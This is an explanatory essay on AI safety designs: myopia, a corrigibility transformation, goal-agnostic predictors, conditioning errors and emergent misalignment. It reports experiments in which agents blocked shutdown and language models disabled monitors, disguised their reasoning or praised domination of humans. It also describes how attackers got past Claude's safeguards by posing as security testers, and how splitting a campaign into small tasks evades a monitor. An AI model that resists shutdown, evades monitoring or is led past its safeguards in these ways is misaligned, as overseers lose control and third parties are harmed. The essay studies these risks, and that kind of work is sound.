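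A myopic model would be indifferent to everything outside the question it is answering. If inspectors could confirm that a model is myopic, they could rule out that it is cooperating during training in order to defect later.

Hubinger did not think this was enough. The model would also need adversarial training against other failures and a safe task, such as imitating a person who can consult the model. Myopia might even improve performance on that task. A model that also optimized the accuracy of its later predictions could answer the person with blank text, because someone who gets no help is easier to predict.

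Even if a model is indifferent, it might search for a good plan or program and find one that is not. Hubinger proposed checking that every search inside the model applies the same restriction to its results, which gives inspectors considerably more to verify.

### How the Corrigibility Transformation works

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. The method covers shutdown and goal changes ("updates" in the paper) that arrive through channels the developers have designated.

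Suppose an agent gets 100 for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile with a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown request. A detour to a button that blocks such requests costs 10. The method has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. The off switch becomes a polite request, and every action a now has two versions, a₀ (refusing updates) and a₁ (accepting them).
2. Predict the total future reward of each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses updates. Call this Q(s, a₀), where s is the current situation.
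3. Pay that amount for the action whether or not the agent refuses, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts.
4. Make the agent care only about this immediate payment, and issue the payment after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out.

The new reward is

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0.

With δ = 1, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
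|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | 50 | 101 |
| Detour to the button, refusing shutdown | 90 | 90 |
| Detour to the button, accepting shutdown | 90 | 91 |

The original agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If its developers remove the option to refuse, it takes the detour, which is then worth 90 compared with 50 for the direct route. The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It gains nothing from the button, because its reward is already calculated as if no update will stop it. It also has no reason to provoke a shutdown request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one comes.

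### What Hudson proved

The paper defines a goal as corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if designated updates were guaranteed not to take effect. Hudson proves that the transformation produces such a goal from any goal that places no intrinsic value on being preserved. Until the first update request, the transformed agent also does as well on the original goal as the original agent would. This assumes that the results of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has.

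If updates never took effect, no other corrigible goal would serve the original goal better than the transformed one. The transformed agent will also let people interrupt an action halfway through, and it has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, because it receives its reward before tampering could change that reward.

An extension covers agents that the agent creates. The creator can refuse updates on their behalf, its reward is calculated as if it does refuse them, and it receives a large penalty for creating an agent that isn't corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents, and nobody has a general definition of which actions belong on it.

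### Tests in small worlds and on language models

Hudson first tested the method in a grid where two tiles each had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. Only one tile used a designated channel, and the agent could disable each tile with its own button. Across 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of cases, close to the highest possible figure. An agent with ordinary training accepted it in 6%, and one given a large reward for accepting did so in 9%. Agents that could not refuse instead pressed the button to block the request in 62.5% of cases.

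In the other grid, agents earned rewards for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted the update in 98% of episodes, compared with 5% under ordinary training. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates reached 96% in the same setting, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

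For language models, Hudson used programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating on the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and shut it down if it planned to cheat. In one condition, the model's goal was to pass the tests and it could disable the monitor. In another, the prompt described the transformed version of that goal. Averaged over three models, the results were:

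| Behaviour | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated on the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The models kept cheating but stopped protecting themselves from being caught. This is the intended effect of the method, which changes how an agent treats correction without changing the rest of its goal. However, the experiment changed only the prompt and did not compare the transformed goal with a plain instruction to leave the monitor on. Google DeepMind's shutdown tests suggest that a clear instruction can have a large effect by itself, so the result is weak evidence that the transformation itself caused the change.

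### Limits of the transformation

In training, an agent must sometimes actually refuse updates, or its predictions about what would happen if it refused will become inaccurate. Hudson would make these refusals less frequent over time. Blocking requests by other means must also have at least a slight downside for the agent, because the reward doesn't discourage a method that has none.

Like the bank forecaster, a predictor that optimises for accuracy may use its predictions to steer the choice towards actions whose results are easy to foresee. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete so that neither gains from influencing the choice.

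The theory also assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory. A commenter on Hudson's post objected that language models can choose to reason in other ways, and a myopic agent that does not reason causally may act for the long run, as in the button problem. Hudson expects ordinary training to favour causal reasoning but knows of no robust way to ensure it.

A transformed agent may still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or accidentally block the request. It accepts correction, but it won't tell people that they need to correct it unless its original goal includes keeping them informed.

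### A long-range planner that accepts shutdown

Corrigibility does not require a short horizon. An agent could plan a city's water supply for the next 50 years while ranking obedience to shutdown requests, and keeping the shutdown switch available, strictly above its water supply goals. If the city told it to stop halfway through construction, it would stop, because no future gain in water supply could outweigh the request.

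*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a formal design of this kind, with five separate utility functions for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task. They are weighted so that a lower priority can't override a higher one. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a person deciding whether to switch off an AI, and gives guarantees for settings with many steps and incomplete information.

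One of Hudson's theorems seems to contradict this, but it uses a stricter standard than obeying every request. It shows that if an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, any "interruptible" goal must be myopic, with a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. To be interruptible, an agent must obey every request, and the chance of an interruption must never affect which action it prefers. The water planner might obey every request and still fail this standard by choosing, from two equally obedient schedules, the one that people are less likely to interrupt. Hudson's agent is also myopic only in what it values, because the prediction behind its reward can extend 50 years ahead.

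### What a system without aims does about its own errors

A system without aims has no reason to resist correction, but not resisting is a minimal form of corrigibility. Suppose a hospital uses a predictor to estimate safe drug doses from patients' weights, and a software change starts sending the weights in pounds instead of kilograms. The predictor treats 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. It would not resist retraining, but it has no aim that would lead it to report the problem, so if the doctors trust its figures, nobody will try to correct it.

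A test of obedience would miss this failure. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for testing whether AI agents comply with shutdown requests, and warns that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never sending one. The dose predictor would also get a perfect score, and its error could keep the operator from sending a request without any manipulation.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A system without aims won't do this on its own initiative. People can ask a predictor how likely its last answer is to be wrong, but this helps only if they think to ask and if the bad data behind a wrong answer hasn't also made the predictor confident in it.

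Corrigible systems can be agents, as Harms's coffee-fetching assistant would be. Christiano's broad definition requires them to be agents, because looking for faults and reporting them so that people stay in control means choosing actions for their results. The model could still be a non-agentic predictor if the deployed system around it found and reported the faults. For example, ordinary software could compare the hospital's dose estimates with past prescriptions every hour and alert a pharmacist if the estimates suddenly doubled.

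## What goes wrong when a goal-agnostic system is given the wrong conditions?

A goal-agnostic predictor follows its conditions, whether or not they match what people wanted. A conditioning error is a prompt or training signal that selects behaviour its author did not intend. Such errors can be dangerous even if the predictor has no goals, because the characters it produces may have them.

### How a predictor without goals plays to win

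porby's main example is chess. A broad predictor that has learned from many games can continue a game at whatever strength its input implies. If the input implies a superhuman player, a strong enough predictor will usually beat a human. The simulated player prefers winning positions, but the predictor doesn't.

The *FAQ* compares this player with an imaginary computer of unlimited power that searches all possible actions for the one that minimises its chance of losing. Both would win, and their moves might look the same. But the searching machine might also drug its opponent, because nothing in its goal counts against that. The simulated player comes from records of chess, so it only plays chess unless somebody conditions the predictor to do otherwise. porby doubts that the simulated player has a deep wish to win, and thinks the simplest description is a machine for continuing a chess record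 at the right strength.

In a comment below the *FAQ*, porby says that whatever people build on a goal-agnostic foundation almost certainly won't be goal-agnostic itself. A chess partner or a travel agent, for example, is useful because it favours some results over others. porby also expects that strongly optimising a simulacrum without extreme care would probably end badly.

### When a hard request selects a dangerous author

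Suppose a user asks a very capable predictor for a correct solution to an unsolved problem. To continue the text, the predictor has to infer who might have written it. Suppose that dangerous optimisers write one text in a million and ordinary experts write the rest. An expert's text solves the problem with probability one in a billion, and an optimiser's solves it with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a solution comes from an optimiser are

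(10^−6 × 0.1) / (1 × 10^−9) = 100 to 1.

About 99% of solutions would therefore come from optimisers, although the predictor doesn't favour them and they write almost none of its unprompted text. The rarity clause doesn't prevent this, because it covers only random samples.

The example simplifies an argument that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues made in 2023. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a prompt as an observation from which the predictor infers what the rest of the world is like. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely played by two exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, the same becomes true of other excellent work.

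The odds of 100 to 1 depend heavily on how far the request exceeds human ability. If experts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the problem, the odds would be 10,000 to 1 against an optimiser. At one in ten million, the two kinds of author would be equally likely.

The example also leaves out harmless AI systems. If such systems wrote one text in 10,000 and solved the problem as often as the optimisers, only about 1% of solutions would come from dangerous optimisers. Selecting a superhuman chess player is safe for a similar reason, since chess programs only play chess. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that relying on harmless AI authors works only if AI was likely to turn out safe anyway.

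Finally, the calculation conditions on a correct solution, but a prompt can only describe a text that looks like one. If one ordinary text in 10,000 falsely claims to solve the problem, such texts outnumber the optimisers' solutions by 1,000 to 1. A prompt that contains only a promising title will then probably produce an answer that is bad but not dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a mild version of this with GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it produced text claiming a full solution, though that doesn't mean it had one. A user who kept adding evidence of quality, such as expert endorsements, would rule out more of the false claims and could be left with the optimisers.

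The predictor can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the author it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

### Asking for less

One remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a predictor may already assign some probability, say 10^−4, to a hidden AI that can fake any evidence. A disaster with a probability of 10^−2 is still 100 times likelier than that. If the prompt describes two independent events this rare, a hidden AI faking the evidence is as likely as both events having happened. With three such events, the hidden AI is 100 times likelier.

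Feeding the predictor's research back to it as a new prompt has a similar effect, because a year's worth of research is much harder to explain when it appears overnight. Separate runs avoid this problem, but if each has an independent 1% chance of imitating a dangerous author, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 runs will do so.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest making less ambitious requests. Developers could rank requests from most to least plausible, try them in order, and stop when the answers stop improving. Any more ambitious request would make the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the answer. Hubinger and colleagues think conditioning alone cannot safely produce work that no conceivable human society could produce.

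This is hard to reconcile with porby's 70% estimate that roughly goal-agnostic designs can safely provide strongly superhuman ability. Training a predictor on examples labelled by quality might resolve the conflict. According to *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, such a predictor can learn to play a game somewhat better than any player in its data. It is unclear how far this would extend to open-ended research, where a mistake about what counts as better is harder to notice.

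### Drift over long outputs

A good prompt may have less influence as the output grows, because each new token becomes part of the input. Suppose each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of switching the text to an unwanted character, and the text never switches back. After 10,000 tokens, only about 37% of texts would have avoided the switch. But if each later token had a 1% chance of switching the text back, the unwanted character would produce only about 1% of the tokens in a long text.

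porby relies on this kind of recovery and compares it to a long drive with a map. A driver can take fifteen wrong turns and still arrive by checking the map again. Researchers can measure how well a model recovers by scoring its long outputs with the tests they used to train its conditions. porby counts jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's training, as a rapid form of drift.

A reminder to check for errors may fail once the character has changed, because if the text now reads like the diary of a reckless engineer, its most likely continuation may be a reckless check. A separate model with its own prompt is less exposed to this problem.

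The implied author can also change as a text grows. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI. When they asked for the author at the end of the article, it answered "an AI writer", but when they asked right after the title, it answered "Sophia". The article's prose may have led the model to predict a machine author. The example is weak evidence for this, because instruction training may have made the model more likely to call itself an AI, and Sophia is the name of a well-known robot. A model that did recognise its own writing would face the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, since whatever it wrote next would be correct.

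### Unsafe successors

When a request for a recipe returns a program that launches a powerful agent, the cause can also be that the request selected the wrong kind of author. A request for a good recipe selects cooks, who don't write such programs. But a request for the tastiest dinner that could possibly exist might select an agent instead, since one that ran a million kitchen experiments could find a better recipe than any in a cookbook.

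porby relies on the predictor to infer what the user wants, but a footnote in the *FAQ* concedes that producing text that reflects an understanding is different from using that understanding in practice. Inference also helps less when the user does want a program. If a company asks for software to run its purchasing, a safe program and an unsafe one may look alike. porby thinks people would have to secure such a plan like any other dangerous plan, and that this may be more than they can manage quickly.

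### Vast effects that nobody intended

Max H, a commenter on the *FAQ*, warned that even when neither the user nor the system wants anything bad, a system without aims could have enormous, irreversible effects because nothing made it check for them.

Suppose a company asks for a microbe that digests plastic waste. The system designs one that works, but the microbe also spreads to cables and water pipes around the world. The system could have predicted this, but nobody asked it to. Max H imagines such a system explaining afterwards that it could have thought harder about the consequences, but didn't want anything. It is far better than people at inventing technology but only slightly better at being careful. Max H wouldn't expect a true superintelligence with goals to make this mistake, but concedes that such accidents might still be easier to deal with than a misaligned superintelligence.

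porby agreed that this could happen and classed it as accidental misuse. In porby's view, people would have failed to turn the predictor into an agent that avoids massive, irreversible actions until it is sure of them and has probably consulted people. This reply identifies the mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely. The caution has to come from the conditions, and people may forget to ask for it when they don't see the danger.

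### porby's safeguards

porby's first safeguard is to use the predictor's own understanding to fill the gaps in a request. Nobody could write a scoring rule for good advice about a complicated family quarrel, but by 2023 GPT-4 could give reasonable advice because it had learned a rough mixture of human values. A prompt can therefore ask for what a careful engineer would do, without listing every precaution.

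People should also avoid optimising hard for a badly specified goal. A maximiser seeks the highest score, a satisficer accepts anything above a threshold, and a quantiliser picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions a person might take. The *FAQ* recommends none of them when the score is wrong. Even a quantiliser limited to humanlike actions could resemble a tireless human killer if its target were bad enough.

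Independent checks can then catch some of the remaining errors. If three monitors each miss 5% of dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous output in 8,000 gets past all three. But monitors built from the same predictor could easily miss the same dangerous outputs, and if all three do, one in 20 gets past.

porby accepts that training data may not teach a clear enough idea of mild optimisation, and that conditions that work in simple cases may fail in complex ones. Without a proof, porby was about 90% confident that reality would be closer to the optimistic view than to the critics', assuming AI kept developing along the path that seemed likeliest in 2023.

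### Fine-tuning as a lasting condition

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor into a product, is also a form of conditioning. One common method rewards good outputs and penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution. Let p(y | x) be the original probability of output y given input x, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of this training is

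q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β).

This works like Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence. Suppose that dangerous optimisers write one text in a million and earn 1 point more reward per text than ordinary authors. When the penalty β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the model imitates a dangerous optimiser by e^10, or about 22,000, which still leaves odds of about 45 to 1 against. Halving β to 0.05 raises the multiplier to e^20, which makes the model about 485 times likelier to imitate a dangerous optimiser than an ordinary author.

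Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, fine-tuning affects every later use of the model. In 2023, porby suspected that chatbots had moved slightly away from goal agnosticism because their helpful character no longer depended on a prompt, but expected the difference to look mostly like noise. Heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards, like the simulated runner's, worried porby more.

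A reward can also be as ambiguous as a prompt. If a developer adds a score for niceness to a score for correctness, a total of 1 could mean 0.5 for each, or 0.95 for niceness and 0.05 for correctness. Scoring the qualities separately removes this ambiguity, but only for the qualities the developer thought to score.

### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its character far beyond that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in 2025, and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open questions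 unrelated to coding, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

Models trained on secure code did not change like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intentions matter more than the code itself. A helpful assistant is unlikely to hide flaws in someone's program, so the training makes the model more likely to act as a character who would, and it also acts as that character when answering other questions.

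*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this the inference account. The alternative is that training changes parts of the network that also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers found that four unrelated kinds of bad data shared a small set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning. Even the first training step was linked to broad misalignment, and the strength of the link depended on the intent the data implied. These results support the inference account, but they come from only one model.

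The character may come from fiction and other human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched one million web documents for the sources of the features that cause emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. By changing the strength of a single feature, they raised misalignment in an aligned model to as much as 62%, or brought a misaligned model nearly back to normal.

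Fine-tuning on bad data does not always produce the same persona, however. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Asking a model whether it is aligned is therefore not a reliable test of how it behaves.

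Developers may not be able to spot the error in the data either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This is harder to explain as an inference about the author, because the numbers don't visibly suggest a bad author.

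The size of the effect varies a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from selected questions, and the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0% to 40.7%.

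These results don't mean that the models acquired a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed, and giving an offensive answer doesn't make a model a dangerous optimiser. But if a similar shift made a highly capable model imitate a dangerous optimiser in even 1% of random samples, the model would fail the rarity clause.

### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

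porby's argument about chess and antichess suggests that varied training data should tie each behaviour to its own context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this happens, but that the context can be wider than anyone intended.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But the misalignment spread from fish recipes to other questions about fishing and the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to someone who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

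When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a coding format. In that format, it was 22.3% even for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour also produced models that looked aligned until the prompt contained a coding cue. Dubiński and colleagues obtained similar results with "inoculation prompting", which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Similar statements in later prompts could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned an educational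 purpose, although such training had looked safe in the original experiment.

A model that misbehaves only after a cue is closer to goal agnosticism than one that always misbehaves, because its behaviour depends on its input. It is also more likely to pass a safety test that omits the cue.

### Pretraining text about AI

The text a model first learns from can affect how it portrays an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Where they added text, it made up about 1% of the training data and covered only some of the scenarios:

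| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in covered scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the results for ordinary text and for added text about misaligned AI are weak evidence that models learn to imitate bad AI. Adding text about aligned AI had a much clearer effect, which carried over to scenarios the added text didn't cover.

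The benefit also lasted through assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time in covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on added text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after assistant training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

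### Would another property have caught the error?

The other four properties would catch some of these errors, but mostly under extra conditions:

| Error | Myopia | Non-agency | Tool use | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request selects a dangerous author | No | Not by itself | If the user can recognise a harmful answer | If every character has it |
| The character drifts | No | Not by itself | If someone reads along | If it doesn't drift away too |
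| An answer contains an unsafe successor | No | No | If someone inspects the program before running it | If the system checks what it creates |
| A plan has vast unintended effects | No | No | If someone foresees them | If the system looks for them |
| Training changes the character | No | Not by itself | If the change is visible | If it survives the training |

Myopia doesn't prevent these errors, because they can all arise while a model is only predicting the next token. Hubinger and colleagues assume a myopic predictor from the start.

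An ordinary text predictor can be non-agentic and still make all of these errors. LawZero's proposed predictor might avoid some of them, because it would estimate whether a solution is correct instead of writing as the solution's author would. Its output would also be a single probability, which leaves little room for drift. But even if it correctly estimated that a successor program would produce an excellent dinner, someone would still have to ask what else the program might do.

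Using a system as a tool helps most when a person can judge the result before it has any effect. Users of the fine-tuned GPT-4o would notice praise for Nazis, but many would miss a security flaw in their code. Few people could have foreseen what the plastic-eating microbe would do.

Active corrigibility addresses Max H's case most directly, because an agent that wants people to be able to fix mistakes has a reason to avoid irreversible ones. But if corrigibility is only one of a predictor's possible characters, the wrong prompt can produce a different one. Training corrigibility into the model, as Harms proposes, would make it less dependent on the prompt but could expose it to the kind of broad change that Betley and colleagues found. Accepting correction is also not enough, since the models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on 10,000 good examples did not resist the retraining but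 still misbehaved when given the right cue.

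## Does any of these properties prevent misuse?

None of the five properties prevents misuse. Corrigibility comes closest, because a corrigible system will refuse a criminal's request if the people in charge of it want it to. But it offers no protection when the criminal is in charge.

In the *FAQ*, porby says that goal agnosticism does not prevent misuse by itself, and that people should treat the core abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In a comment below it, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse. That is about 23 percentage points for misuse and 7 for everything else, including AI systems with goals of their own. Porby counts accidents like the plastic-eating microbe as misuse, as well as crimes.

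The safety case by Bengio and colleagues likewise leaves out deliberate misuse.

### Why strict goal agnosticism rules out built-in refusal

The rarity clause makes dangerous behaviour hard to reach by accident without making it hard to request. Picking out DevilBot among the 10^500 positions of porby's switch takes only log₂(10^500) ≈ 1,661 bits of information, or about 208 bytes, the length of a long sentence. porby argues that developers are unlikely to specify a highly capable villain by mistake, because their mistakes would have to supply all the right information, but a clever and malicious user can supply it on purpose.

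One obvious protection against misuse is a model that refuses harmful requests whatever the prompt. Suppose a model never helps make a nerve agent, even when its own developers ask. The simplest description of its behaviour is that it prefers a world in which it has not helped anyone make one. It has that preference for every input, so it fails the preference clause. porby accepts this result and calls such cases "prosocial deviations" from goal agnosticism, which need not be dangerous.

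The preference clause allows a refusal that is only a mapping from input to output, such as one triggered by the name of the chemical, but a user can get around it by avoiding the name. To survive rewording and false explanations, a refusal has to depend on what the answer would probably lead to, and a model that refuses on that basis is best described as having a preference about the world. Strict goal agnosticism therefore excludes the refusals most likely to stop a determined attacker.

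Jailbreaks illustrate the same conflict. porby took them as a sign that the values of the helpful assistant character were not unconditional in the chatbots of 2023. The weakness that let people misuse those chatbots was also evidence that they were still close to goal-agnostic.

Developers who want to keep the model goal-agnostic have to get refusals from its conditions or from the software around it. How well these hold up depends on whether an attacker is a customer or has a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model:

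| Source of the refusal | Customer of a hosted service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The company's prompt | Can sometimes get round it with a jailbreak | Can delete it |
| Fine-tuning | Can sometimes get round it with a jailbreak | Can train it away |
| Software that checks outputs | Can try to get a harmful output past it | Can run the model without it |

Giving up goal agnosticism would not fully prevent misuse. Someone with the weights could also train away an unconditional preference, unless the model resisted the training, in which case it would not be corrigible.

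### A spying campaign made of ordinary-looking tasks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

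Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. The operators got round this training by posing as security professionals testing defences. Their software also split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

Dividing an attack into separate tasks can hide it from a monitor. Suppose one in 1,000 customers who request security work is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest tester to request each task in a campaign. After one task, the probability that the customer is an attacker is only about 0.3%. After ten tasks, if each is independent evidence, the odds are 3^10 / 999, or about 59 to 1. A monitor that considers the whole history would calculate a probability of about 98%, while one that judges each task separately would never have a good reason to stop the work.

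This is a problem for any system that considers only the current step, but a myopic system might not refuse even if it were given the whole plan. Imagine a locksmith who cares only about what happens before she closes at 5 p.m. A customer asks her to copy a key and mentions that he will use it for a burglary at midnight. She may dislike burglary, but this one will happen too late to matter to her. A value-myopic AI would likewise have no reason to refuse help with a theft planned for next month. A consequence-blind AI would have no reason to refuse help with an immediate theft either, because no effect of its output can count against that output.

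Training with far-sighted approval, as in MONA, could teach a myopic agent to refuse harmful requests. But the agent would learn to refuse what its overseer disapproves of, so an agent trained by a spy agency would not learn to refuse spying.

A non-agentic predictor favours neither the attacker nor the victim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the predictor's training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but also not a "saint". The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no goal of upholding that principle.

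### Human oversight by the wrong humans

The spying campaign had some of the human oversight that supporters of tool AI recommend. People approved the move from gathering information to breaking in and made the final decisions about which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings before approving the next stage. But the people giving approval were the spies, and leaving decisions to the user protects others only if the user means well.

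Limiting the AI to giving advice would still have slowed the campaign. If the operators contributed 10–20% of the effort, Claude let them do five to ten times as much as they could have done alone. They would have lost much of this advantage if they had needed to carry out every step themselves. But they had built their own software to let Claude act, and people planning a crime are unlikely to obey a rule against building it.

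### Accepting correction without accepting manipulation

A corrigible agent would be most useful against misuse if its principal were an honest company and the attacker were only a customer. If Anthropic had been the principal of an agent like the one Harms proposed, the agent would have had a reason to tell Anthropic when it noticed that a supposed security tester was working on 30 unrelated organisations. If the spies had been its principal, it would have reported to them instead, perhaps to warn them that Anthropic was likely to notice.

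The agent also has to know which instructions come from its principal. Suppose someone tells the agent that its refusal to discuss a certain poison is a bug and that it should stop refusing. The same message is a correction if it comes from the developers but an attempt at manipulation if it comes from a stranger. If the agent believes every such message, it effectively treats every user as its principal, but if it believes none of them, even its developers can't correct it in conversation.

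Developers can avoid this choice by sending corrections only through a designated channel, as Hudson's method does. The agent can then treat a customer's claim to be in charge as mere information. This would not have stopped the spies, who needed only a believable false reason for ordinary-looking work and never had to pose as Anthropic's staff.

A designated channel doesn't help against someone who steals the weights, because the thief can retrain the model directly. To resist thieves and still cooperate with its developers, the model would have to tell them apart. Suppose it judges correctly 99% of the time, and one retraining attempt in 1,000 is by a thief. It would then resist about ten legitimate corrections for every thief it resisted. A model that accepts retraining from anyone avoids this problem but doesn't stop the thief.

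### What the strongest models can do without safeguards

The damage a malicious user can do depends on how capable the model is without its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards on two models and had them try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

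The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These were the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
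| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In the 2025 campaign, by contrast, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start, so a similar real company could be harder to break into. The institute still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought the models could probably do more, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models had done original security research, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests.

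The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The user supplies the goal, so the model doesn't need one of its own. These models are trained agents rather than ideal predictors, but a goal-agnostic predictor of equal skill would be just as useful to an attacker who conditioned it to continue an expert's work.

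### Restricting access

One remedy is to keep a model on its developer's computers and let customers use it only through an API, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers. A commenter on the *FAQ* recommended this because they could not see how a powerful system could be consistently safe if users were free to modify it. porby agreed that, in the extreme case, releasing such systems would give everyone "end-the-world buttons".

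Hosting the model allowed Anthropic to investigate the spying campaign, ban the accounts and notify the affected organisations. But Anthropic spotted the campaign only after the attacks had begun.

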